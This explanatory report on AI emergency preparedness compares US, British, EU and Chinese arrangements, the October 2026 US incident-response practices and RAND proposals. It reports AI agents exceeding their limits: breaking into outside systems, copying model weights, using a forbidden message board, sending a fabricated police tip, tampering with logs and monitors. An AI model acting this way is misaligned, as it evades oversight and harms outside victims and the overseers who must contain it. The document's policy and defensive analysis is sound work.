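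Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants to know the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He also said that companies are responsible when their AI systems hack websites, and cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory incident reporting. This would partly restore the reporting rules in Biden's order, which Trump abolished in 2025, though those rules covered training and test results rather than incidents. Compulsory incident reporting would need a legal basis, and the SIF has not said whether it would use an existing law or ask Congress for a new one.

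The Justice Department has since created its own task force on AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force coordinates the department's investigations and is its main contact with the SIF. The task force's founding memorandum of 13 October focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters.

By early December, the SIF had made public statements and agreed dates with companies, but there was no sign of its own report or the one from the science advisers.

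### Is coming second the greater risk?

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The administration argues that strict oversight would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on. The United States could then face a rival with better tools for cyberattacks and war, and would have less say over how the world uses AI. Officials also fear that detailed rules would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, over new competitors.

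Critics reply that being first does not protect against losing control of one's own system. The Hugging Face intrusion began at a leading American company. Critics also doubt that companies will police themselves well while racing one another. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Cybernews reports that lawmakers from both parties have called for more action.

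The disagreement depends partly on how far ahead the United States is and how much a given safety measure would slow development. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. Because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, that gap is a rough estimate of the US lead over China. A six-month pause could use up most of such a lead, which supports the administration's case against pauses. This reasoning does not apply to compulsory reporting or independent audits, because a company can keep developing its models while it reports an incident or opens its records to an auditor.

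Self-regulation is another option, between voluntary promises and a new regulator. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists self-regulation among the priorities for the SIF. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. American stockbrokers answer to an industry body that can fine or expel them, but the SEC supervises that body and the law requires most brokers to join. An AI equivalent without similar supervision and compulsory membership would have trouble disciplining a company that chose to leave.

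### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

In section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to do longer-term work on AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must develop policies for adopting AI, assess how the technology is likely to progress, and analyse its risks and what adversaries are doing. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

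The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its subjects include artificial general intelligence, which makes it one of the few American bodies with a legal duty to consider AI systems far more advanced than today's. Unlike the SIF, it was created by an act of Congress, so a president cannot simply abolish it.

If the Pentagon kept to the April deadline, the committee should have met at least twice by December. There is no known public account of a meeting, but the committee may meet in private. Some or all of its report could also be classified.

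The committee advises the Pentagon and has no authority over AI companies. Its forecasts could still help the SIF, but the SIF's own report is due one to twelve days later, so it would have little time to use them unless the two groups shared drafts.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Department of Energy the main job of assessing advanced AI. Within 90 days of the bill's passage, the department would have to start testing systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including for loss of control. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including the model itself if asked, and could not release a system without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

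The senators define loss of control broadly, to include any system that disobeys its instructions, changes its own safety rules without permission or undermines attempts to shut it down. OpenAI's agents would probably have met this definition in July 2026, although the incident fell well short of the international report's definition. The department would therefore see many minor cases and have to separate them from the few that threatened the country.

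The Department of Energy already has supercomputers, secure laboratories and long experience of testing nuclear weapons technology. But it also promotes AI, and in NSPM-11 the White House instructed it to find national security uses for the technology. A department that both tests and promotes AI might be reluctant to report bad news. Collecting the most powerful models in government laboratories would also create an attractive target for spies.

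Besides testing, the bill would require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight and give Congress options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

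### Who would run an American response?

These documents don't make clear who would be in command during an AI emergency. The closest precedent is a 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents. It made the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) responsible for pursuing the attackers and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping victims protect their systems, which CISA now does within the department. The director of national intelligence, a post Clayton now holds, had a supporting role.

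That division would suit an AI agent that breaks into company networks, but it fits less well if the agent is spreading through rented computers and its developer can't stop it. The FBI's main job under the directive is to find the culprit, but in this case everyone may already know which company made the model. Someone would have to direct the developer, several cloud companies and perhaps foreign governments within hours. The White House could give Clayton that job, but he coordinates intelligence agencies and has no general authority over domestic emergencies.

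### Britain

Under Britain's lead government department system, the department that plans for a risk also runs the national response if it happens. The health department, for example, leads on a pandemic. This lets officials work with people and organisations they already know.

Britain's science department, DSIT, leads on AI policy. It includes AISI, so it has the experts, the AI risk register and daily contact with developers. It does not run hospitals, police forces or power stations, so it would need other departments to act in almost any serious emergency.

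The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, runs Britain's crisis system. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The minister of the lead department usually chairs it, but the prime minister can take over. When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office decides.

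An AI incident could easily cause confusion about who leads the response. Suppose AI agents disrupt payments and hospital records, and for the first day nobody knows that AI is involved. The health department would look after the hospitals and the Treasury would deal with the banks. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would investigate what looked like an ordinary cyberattack. DSIT might become involved only when someone realised that an AI system was responsible. The Cabinet Office would then have to decide whether to move the lead to DSIT mid-response or leave it where it was, with AISI as an adviser.

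The published material does not clearly state that DSIT would lead the response to an AI emergency. Officials could settle this in advance, and may have done so privately.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek suitable laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said he wanted to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government has not introduced a bill to do either, so testing remains voluntary. Britain also has no dedicated AI regulator. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicines, finance and personal data, so none is responsible for a general-purpose model as a whole.

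### The European Union

The EU has put the most into law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The preamble to the Act mentions models that escape human intent, copy themselves or train other models. A code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks that developers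 must assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and representatives of the member states advise it through the European AI Board. This gives Europe a clearer formal route from expert warning to official action than either Britain or the United States has. But most frontier developers are American, so the AI Office must assess models built, tested and first used on another continent. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less certain how far the AI Office could investigate a system that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

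Member states keep most of the remaining responsibilities. National authorities supervise most AI products in use, such as software that helps a hospital choose treatments. The EU AI Act does not cover military or national security uses. National governments also run the police, emergency services and armed forces, while EU bodies help them share information and equipment. In a major crisis, the country holding the presidency of the Council of the EU can bring governments and EU institutions together to agree on a common response.

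The division would matter if, for example, rogue agents running in an Irish data centre attacked hospitals in France. The AI Office could demand information from the model's developer, while Irish authorities would have to deal with the data centre and French authorities keep the hospitals running. None of them could direct the others. The EU's networks of national cybersecurity agencies would help them coordinate, because these networks already handle cross-border attacks. But their members specialise in cyberattacks and might not know how an AI agent would react to a partial shutdown.

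### Responsibilities compared

Public documents support the table's first two columns better than the third, where the crisis leads are inferred from general emergency arrangements. Unpublished plans may assign the job differently.

| | Who assesses AI risk | Who coordinates | Who would probably lead in a crisis | Does a public document say so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) tests models with developers' consent; the Pentagon's committee studies future AI | The SIF | The FBI and CISA for a cyber incident, with direction from the White House | Yes for the SIF's coordinating role; no known document names a lead for loss of control |
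| Britain | AISI and the Central AI Risk Function, both in DSIT | DSIT for AI policy; the Cabinet Office for emergency planning | DSIT or the department for the worst-hit sector, with the Cabinet Office coordinating through COBR | Yes for the general system; no known document names a lead for an AI emergency |
| European Union | Developers, under the AI Office's supervision; the scientific panel can issue alerts | The AI Office for general-purpose models, with the European AI Board | National governments, with the Council presidency coordinating a major crisis | Yes for supervision of models and for general crisis arrangements; no known document names a lead for loss of control |

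## What should happen when an AI system acts outside human control?

The US government's advice on rogue AI agents consists mainly of ten voluntary practices for the companies that train and test them. The advice appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA released on 16 October 2026. CAISSI, the centre at NIST that tests frontier AI, wrote it with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI models.

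The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Agents of this kind broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

### What counts as an incident

An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the operator's means of overseeing them. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never specifically forbade it. It can also count if it harms nobody outside the company.

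"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent follows commands that a hacker hid in a web page, or if someone has planted a backdoor in the model.

A cybersecurity incident harms or threatens a computer system or the data on it, while an SI control incident starts with what an AI system does. One event can be both, as these examples show:

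| Event | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| On its own initiative, an agent breaks into another company's server | Yes | Yes |
| On its own initiative, an agent makes a payment that its operator had ruled out | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A hacker's hidden commands make an agent leak data | No | Yes |
| A thief steals customer records without using AI | No | Yes |

A separate category is useful because existing procedures might miss the second case. Security teams normally look for an intruder, and this case doesn't involve one. The agencies' other examples include agents that contact outsiders without permission or move physical machinery in unauthorised ways.

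The categories are harder to apply while an incident is going on. Suppose a company finds one of its agents copying files to an unknown server. If the agent decided to do this itself, the company has a control incident, but if a hacker tricked it, the company has an ordinary cyberattack. It may take days to find out which. In either case, staff have to stop the agent, save the records and check what else it has touched in the meantime. A company that waited to classify the event before reporting it would waste those days.

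The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The forbidden message board that OpenAI's staff noticed their agents using about six weeks before the intrusion would have qualified as at least a near-miss.

NSA (2026) uses a different definition in its press release of 20 October, under which agents must take significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The joint guidance does not require real-world impacts. A company that relied on the press release might conclude that a message board inside its own test system was not worth reporting.

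Both definitions have a much lower threshold than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. An incident can count even if an operator ends it within a minute, so officials need a way to pick out the serious cases. The guidance asks each company to set up its own severity scoring. The agencies list a common method, "Incident Severity Scores", as future work. Until they produce it, companies may rate similar incidents differently.

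### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
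| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". To prepare, companies should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict communication between agents, and have a quick way to stop them. They should pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone or anything with the weights can run the model elsewhere.

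Companies should also decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and automate some of the responses. They should run drills, bring in independent auditors and give outsiders a way to report problems. Senior leaders should let a training run or test begin only when they are satisfied that the risk is acceptable. This leaves the decision with people who may be under commercial pressure to proceed, and because the guidance is voluntary, they are free to ignore an auditor's warning.

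**Detect.** Companies should monitor what agents write and do, as well as the computers and networks they use. The agencies also want companies to protect the monitoring itself, since a capable agent might alter the logs or write text to fool the system checking it. One suggested method is to plant "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so that any agent using it can be identified as acting outside its task.

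A company should automatically shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. According to The Vanguard USA, the company's shutdown policy should also apply when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. A hasty shutdown can destroy evidence, so the company should preserve the model, its environment and the logs, including records of actions the system blocked. According to National Law Review, people should verify the key facts, and any AI used to cross-check them should come from a different model family. A model from the same family might share the fault under investigation.

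Before restarting after an incident, the company should rebuild its systems from copies it has verified and test the monitors and shutdown mechanisms. It should also check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Finally, it should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

Incidents during training need extra care because a model may learn to avoid getting caught if developers simply penalise it whenever they catch it breaking a rule. The agencies therefore recommend a recovery method that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

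The company should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if the agents only used those systems to reach another target. It should share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. It should also notify the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible.

### After a company notifies the government

A company must first meet its legal duties to report to the government, which may include reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA. It can then volunteer further information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. According to National Law Review, these voluntary reports should cover what the agents did without permission, why they did it, and which systems they compromised.

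The company is responsible for all of these steps. National Law Review's summary of the ten practices describes no matching steps for the agencies, such as a deadline for replying or a rule about who warns other developers. The agencies may have internal procedures, but a company that reports a spreading incident on a Saturday night needs to know whether anyone will read the report before Monday.

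*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop NIST held in May 2026, treats the three activities in its title as separate. Information sharing is a continuous exchange, in several directions, that helps everyone learn. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. The voluntary channel to CAISSI and the NSA combines elements of both, since it goes to named agencies but carries no obligation. Neither sharing nor reporting is a response, because an agency can receive an excellent report and still have no plan for acting on it.

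*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), an earlier proposal, gives the government a larger role. A developer would have to make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, then notify a government agency of any incidents. The agency would help change the developer's security and safety procedures, which would make reports more likely to lead to improvements. But if reporting remained voluntary, a company might not report incidents, to avoid having officials rewrite its procedures. The proposal therefore works better with compulsory reporting, which requires legal powers.

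Voluntary guidance can still put pressure on companies. National Law Review's analysis predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The new definitions could appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored the advice and then harmed someone might have to explain itself in court. But a court case comes after the harm, often years later, which is too late to help anyone respond to the incident.

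### The organisations that agents harm

The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance offers less to organisations attacked by someone else's AI agents. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October 2026. His own count, which nobody appears to have checked, is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Victims included the US State Department and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

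His best evidence is the delay in detecting and reporting incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. He writes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim notified on day 84 would have six days to save the earliest records, and a victim notified after four months would have lost them.

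The guidance does ask companies to notify the organisations affected, and prompt notification would have reduced this problem. But a developer can notify a victim only after discovering the incident. The Mitiga co-founder therefore advises organisations to keep their own logs for longer, store them where an agent cannot reach them, and check any account an agent gives of its actions. He also wants them to report such incidents as cyberattacks, because from their side that is what they are. His company sells security services and may profit from this advice, but the long delays support it.

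He also points out a gap in the sixth practice, under which developers should revoke only the credentials they control. If an agent has obtained a password to a hospital's system, the hospital has to cancel the password, but it cannot do so until somebody tells it that the agent has it.

### Earlier exercises and unfinished work

CISA first prepared for attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises in which officials and AI companies talked through invented cyber incidents, and in January 2025 it published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, and outlines what CISA may do with the information. Responding to agents that misbehave without an attacker requires a different playbook, although it would help in both cases if companies were used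 to contacting CISA.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), called for adding AI to existing incident response plans in the public and private sectors, so that a failure does as little damage as possible to critical services. NIST describes the October practices as progress towards this, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the practices are narrower and mainly cover the organisations where an incident starts. Hospitals, banks and public agencies would need their own instructions for how to keep operating when an AI system they depend on fails or acts against them.

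Raunak and Cihon presented their slides at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, two days after OpenAI's agents exchanged their first message. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations took part. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes two of the problems they discussed:

- **Containment.** Responders normally isolate an infected computer. An agent may have access to many tools and online services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. Responders may have to cancel its permissions everywhere.
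- **Evidence.** The same AI system can behave differently in nearly identical conditions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, so they depend on records made at the time.

Full records of prompts and outputs help investigators, but keeping them is disputed on privacy grounds because they may contain medical details or trade secrets. A company that deletes these records quickly protects its users, but it may be unable to explain later what its agent did.

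NIST has since set out plans to revise its core guidance on computer security incidents, possibly in two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and the second would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also plans new work on record-keeping and a permanent group of specialists who could run exercises together. The road map has no deadlines, so AI companies may release several generations of models before NIST finishes.

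The October guidance's list of future work includes severity scores and the use of AI systems to attack and test the controls around critical systems. For now, the agencies advise companies to use AI for such tests only where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm a critical system.

Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, has published an incident response framework that assumes incidents are inevitable. It emphasises whether people can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can contain it. An operator that can't tell how far a problem has spread may have to suspend everything, and in a hospital or a payment network, an unnecessary shutdown could do more damage than the original fault. The EU's AI Act also covers part of incident response, through its duty to report serious incidents.

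### RAND's proposals

A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, RAND made a case for planning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. RAND found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to this or what the best warning signs are. Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and there was no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

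The October 2026 guidance follows several recommendations from Somani and colleagues. They wanted a shared definition, and American agencies now have one for control incidents, though it covers far more than loss of control. They also wanted developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures and to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system, all of which the guidance's first two practices cover.

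Other recommendations remain open. Somani and colleagues advised governments to consider mandatory reporting, but the new channel for reporting control incidents is voluntary. They also recommended protecting employees of AI companies who raise concerns. The agencies ask companies to accept reports from affected outsiders, which is useful, but outsiders cannot see a problem that is still contained within a company. Most importantly, there is still no emergency threshold. Companies score their own incidents, and ministers have no common score for deciding when to step in.

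Somani and colleagues also warned that firewalls and other ordinary cybersecurity tools may not contain an advanced AI system, especially if it gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. The October practices build on existing cybersecurity standards, so they work best against agents that ordinary security can still stop. The incidents so far have involved agents of this kind, but ordinary security may not stop a system that is better at hacking than the people defending against it.

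A second RAND proposal, by Boudreaux and colleagues, followed in October 2025. Gruetzemacher describes it as an argument that response planning is urgent, with a first outline of how to begin. The proposal covers mainly the institutions and governance a response would need. It complements the October 2026 guidance, which sets out what companies should do but does much less to organise the government.

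### Containing a system that resists

The right response also depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher divides incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, the system doesn't resist being stopped. For example, thousands of trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market of money. Disconnecting them from one another would end the problem. He recommends automatic "circuit breakers", which governments and companies can install in advance with fairly little political difficulty.

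In an adversarial incident, the AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to each countermeasure. Gruetzemacher recommends planning a series of increasingly drastic steps, which senior officials would have to authorise. At the lowest level, responders monitor the system more closely and isolate parts of it. At the next level, they shut down networks and cut off the system's computing power, with help from other countries. At the highest level, they shut down power and industrial production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

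Governments need to plan for the effects of their own response, particularly at the highest level. Cutting power over a large area would stop water pumps and hospital equipment, and people would die. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can survive it, so stockpiles of food and medicine would also help against rogue AI. A government without such preparations might hesitate until a shutdown would no longer work.

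One proposal separates containment from a second step, "threat neutralisation". Containment stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation then removes it, including any dormant copies, before officials lift the emergency measures. If they restore the networks too early, the crisis can start again.

In practice, it is difficult to classify incidents as accidental or adversarial. OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, which sounds accidental, but they also deliberately broke through security barriers. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap. He also leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although officials would need both to choose between a circuit breaker and escalation. A sensible government would probably start with measures that work in either case, such as disconnecting the affected machines, and prepare more drastic ones while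 investigators determine which type of incident it is.

### A worked case: an unreleased model on rented servers

In this invented case, an American cloud company discovers on a Friday evening that a customer using a false identity is running a large AI model on 40 rented servers. The model does not match any model on the market. On Saturday, an American developer confirms that it is one of its own unreleased models. Nobody knows whether a thief stole it or an AI agent copied it out.

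The table lists who has a published role at each step. Two of the public bodies in it come from the 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents.

| Step | The developer's job under the key practices | Public body with a related job |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor agents and accept reports from outsiders | CISA, CAISSI and the NSA's centre receive reports |
| Ownership | Preserve evidence and establish what its agents did | The FBI pursues the attackers in a cyber incident |
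| Containment | Stop its agents and revoke their credentials | CISA helps victims protect their systems |
| Public communication | Share information as early as feasible | Depends on who leads the response |
| Recovery | Verify containment before restarting | Depends on who leads the response |

The last two rows are uncertain because no known public document names an American lead for loss of control.

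**Detection.** The developer's monitoring has failed, and a cloud company has found the model by chance. The key practices for developers include setting up a channel for such warnings, but the cloud company does not yet know which developer to call. CAISSI might recognise the model, since several developers give it access to unreleased systems. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which could also reveal a large, unexplained cluster of servers sooner.

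Every day of delay could make the problem bigger. If the number of copies of the model doubled each day, one copy would become 8 after three days, the time AISI took to notice its incident in July, and 512 after nine days, the time OpenAI took. Growth might be much slower in practice because each copy would need money and chips, but responders would not know this at first.

The developer owns the model, but someone also has to take charge of the incident. If a thief took the weights, it is a cybersecurity incident and the FBI has a clear role. If an agent copied the weights on its own initiative, it is also an SI control incident, and the developer has the information that investigators need most. After a theft, there may be two operators: the developer who built the model and the thief who is now running it. An action the thief orders is not "uninstructed", even if the developer would have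 forbidden it.

On Saturday morning, both explanations are still possible. The FBI could start looking for a thief while the developer examines its agents' records, as long as they share what they find. The FBI needs the developer's findings the same day, but the developer's lawyers may slow this down. National Law Review gives the usual legal advice that companies should involve lawyers in their investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep some findings confidential in later court cases.

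The developer can stop its own agents, but the 40 servers belong to the cloud company, which can presumably suspend the account for breaking its terms of service. Before doing so, the company should save the evidence, including the contents of the servers' memory, which disappear when the power goes off. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contracts setting out each supplier's duties in an incident. A contract between the developer and its usual suppliers would not help here, because a stranger rented these servers.

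Suspending the account deals only with the known copies. Somebody must also ask dozens of other cloud companies, some of them abroad, to search for the same model. Those companies need a reliable way to recognise it, and the developer may hesitate to give competitors technical details of an unreleased product. CISA is the most natural body to coordinate the search, since it already helps victims of cyberattacks. It must also be clear by then who decides whether to shut down the known copies at once or watch them for a few hours to find the others. Watching could expose the whole network, but it also gives the system time to copy itself again. Officials would need a legal power to compel any cloud company that refused to cooperate.

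Under the tenth practice, the developer would share information with the public, but its interests may differ from everyone else's. It may want to call the event a theft, which is less embarrassing than an agent escaping. The FBI may want to say nothing, to avoid alerting a suspect. Other cloud companies need details quickly, and the public needs to know whether hospitals, banks and the power supply are safe. If the developer and three agencies make separate statements, at least one of them will probably be wrong. They could agree in advance to make a joint first statement, in which they give the known facts, acknowledge that the cause is still unclear, and say when the next update will come.

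**Recovery.** The developer can follow the seventh practice and check its controls before it resumes work on the model. Establishing that no copies remain elsewhere is much harder. If there are ten hidden copies and each has an independent 90% chance of being found, the chance of finding all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). Even if each has a 99% chance, there is about a 10% chance of missing at least one. Cloud companies would therefore have to keep looking for weeks or months after the last known copy was gone.

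The developer's leaders can decide when their own work is safe to resume, but a public body would have to tell other companies and foreign governments that the emergency is over. That body would need to set out beforehand what evidence it would accept, such as a certain number of weeks without a new copy of the AI system. Otherwise, the developer will press for an early end to the emergency, and officials who fear blame will be reluctant to declare it over.

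## How does China plan for AI emergencies?

China plans for AI emergencies mostly through a general system it built for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. The national emergency plan tells officials to watch for AI security problems, and a standards committee has written a voluntary guide to handling incidents. No known public plan explains how the state would find and stop an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

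### One Plan, Three Systems

China's general emergency system, called "One Plan, Three Systems", dates from the early 2000s. The "plan" is a hierarchy of emergency plans, from the national one down to those of counties, companies and neighbourhood organisations. The three systems are the institutions that take command, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them authority.

The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four stages:

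1. **Prevention and preparedness:** reducing risks and getting plans, staff and supplies ready
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** spotting the signs of an emergency and alerting people
3. **Response and rescue:** containing the emergency and limiting the harm
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** repairing the damage and learning from what happened

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new national plan. It was the first new version in nearly 20 years, according to a Peking University newsletter on urban governance (2025).

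The plan covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and financial crises. In the version printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), the first three types have four severity levels, from "general" to "especially major". City or county leaders normally handle the two lower levels, and provincial leaders handle the two higher ones. If an emergency crosses a boundary or overwhelms local leaders, the next level of government can take over, and the central leadership can create a national command. Officials must also quickly raise the response level for unlikely but extreme events.

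### Where AI appears in the national plan

The plan mentions AI once, listing "AI security" among the things that officials should monitor. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, traffic, food safety and unusual activity in financial markets. The Chinese term for "AI security" can equally mean "AI safety", so the entry could refer to hacked systems, harmful content or an AI system acting on its own.

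The plan's definition of an emergency doesn't mention AI, but it includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, which count as accidents. Many AI incidents would probably fall into one of these categories. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, would then coordinate the response.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that this shows the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list supports a weaker conclusion, because it also includes traffic. Zhang and colleagues also cite a speech by President Xi Jinping, which is better evidence. He told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and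 emergency response" for AI.

The national plan leaves the details of each kind of emergency to specialised plans. For data security, the industry ministry's trial emergency plan defines an incident, sets four severity levels and puts a leading group within the ministry in charge. No public equivalent for AI is known. In June 2026 the State Council issued a plan to modernise the emergency system by 2030, but Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes the plan's tasks as workplace safety and disaster prevention, mitigation and relief.

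### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of AI risk comes from TC260, a technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards. On 9 September 2024, it published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, a non-binding document meant to promote agreement on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the risks it covers include AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction and humans losing control of AI.

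TC260 released version 2.0 a year later with CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the committee kept the overall structure of principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines, but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them. The grade depends on where and at what scale an AI system is used, and on how intelligent it is.

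Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control a governance principle and called for more agreement on addressing it together. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls the new version a "major leap" because its main aim is now to keep AI under human control.

However, the framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. When it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, it means that people could misuse dangerous information, not that an AI system could escape.

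A principle doesn't specify how to detect a runaway system or who should shut it down. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that the CAC guided the project and that the framework could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence.

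Version 3.0 has since come out. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, covered it in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* on 23 September 2026. An issue two weeks earlier covered the CAC's warnings about loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Zhang and colleagues wrote before version 3.0 appeared, so some of the gaps they describe may have narrowed.

### The guide to responding to incidents

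TC260 also published a guide to security incidents in generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, in September 2025. It applies the four stages of the general emergency system to AI. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* sets out what it asks of companies:

- **Prepare:** write response plans for different types and levels of incident, train staff and hold drills. The guide also recommends a dedicated response team.
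- **Monitor:** analyse data from the service and set up automatic alerts.
- **Respond:** assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, restore the service and test it.
- **Review:** evaluate the response, run simulations and keep a record of the lessons.

The guide is also for the government departments that respond to incidents, whereas the American guidance of October 2026 is mainly for companies.

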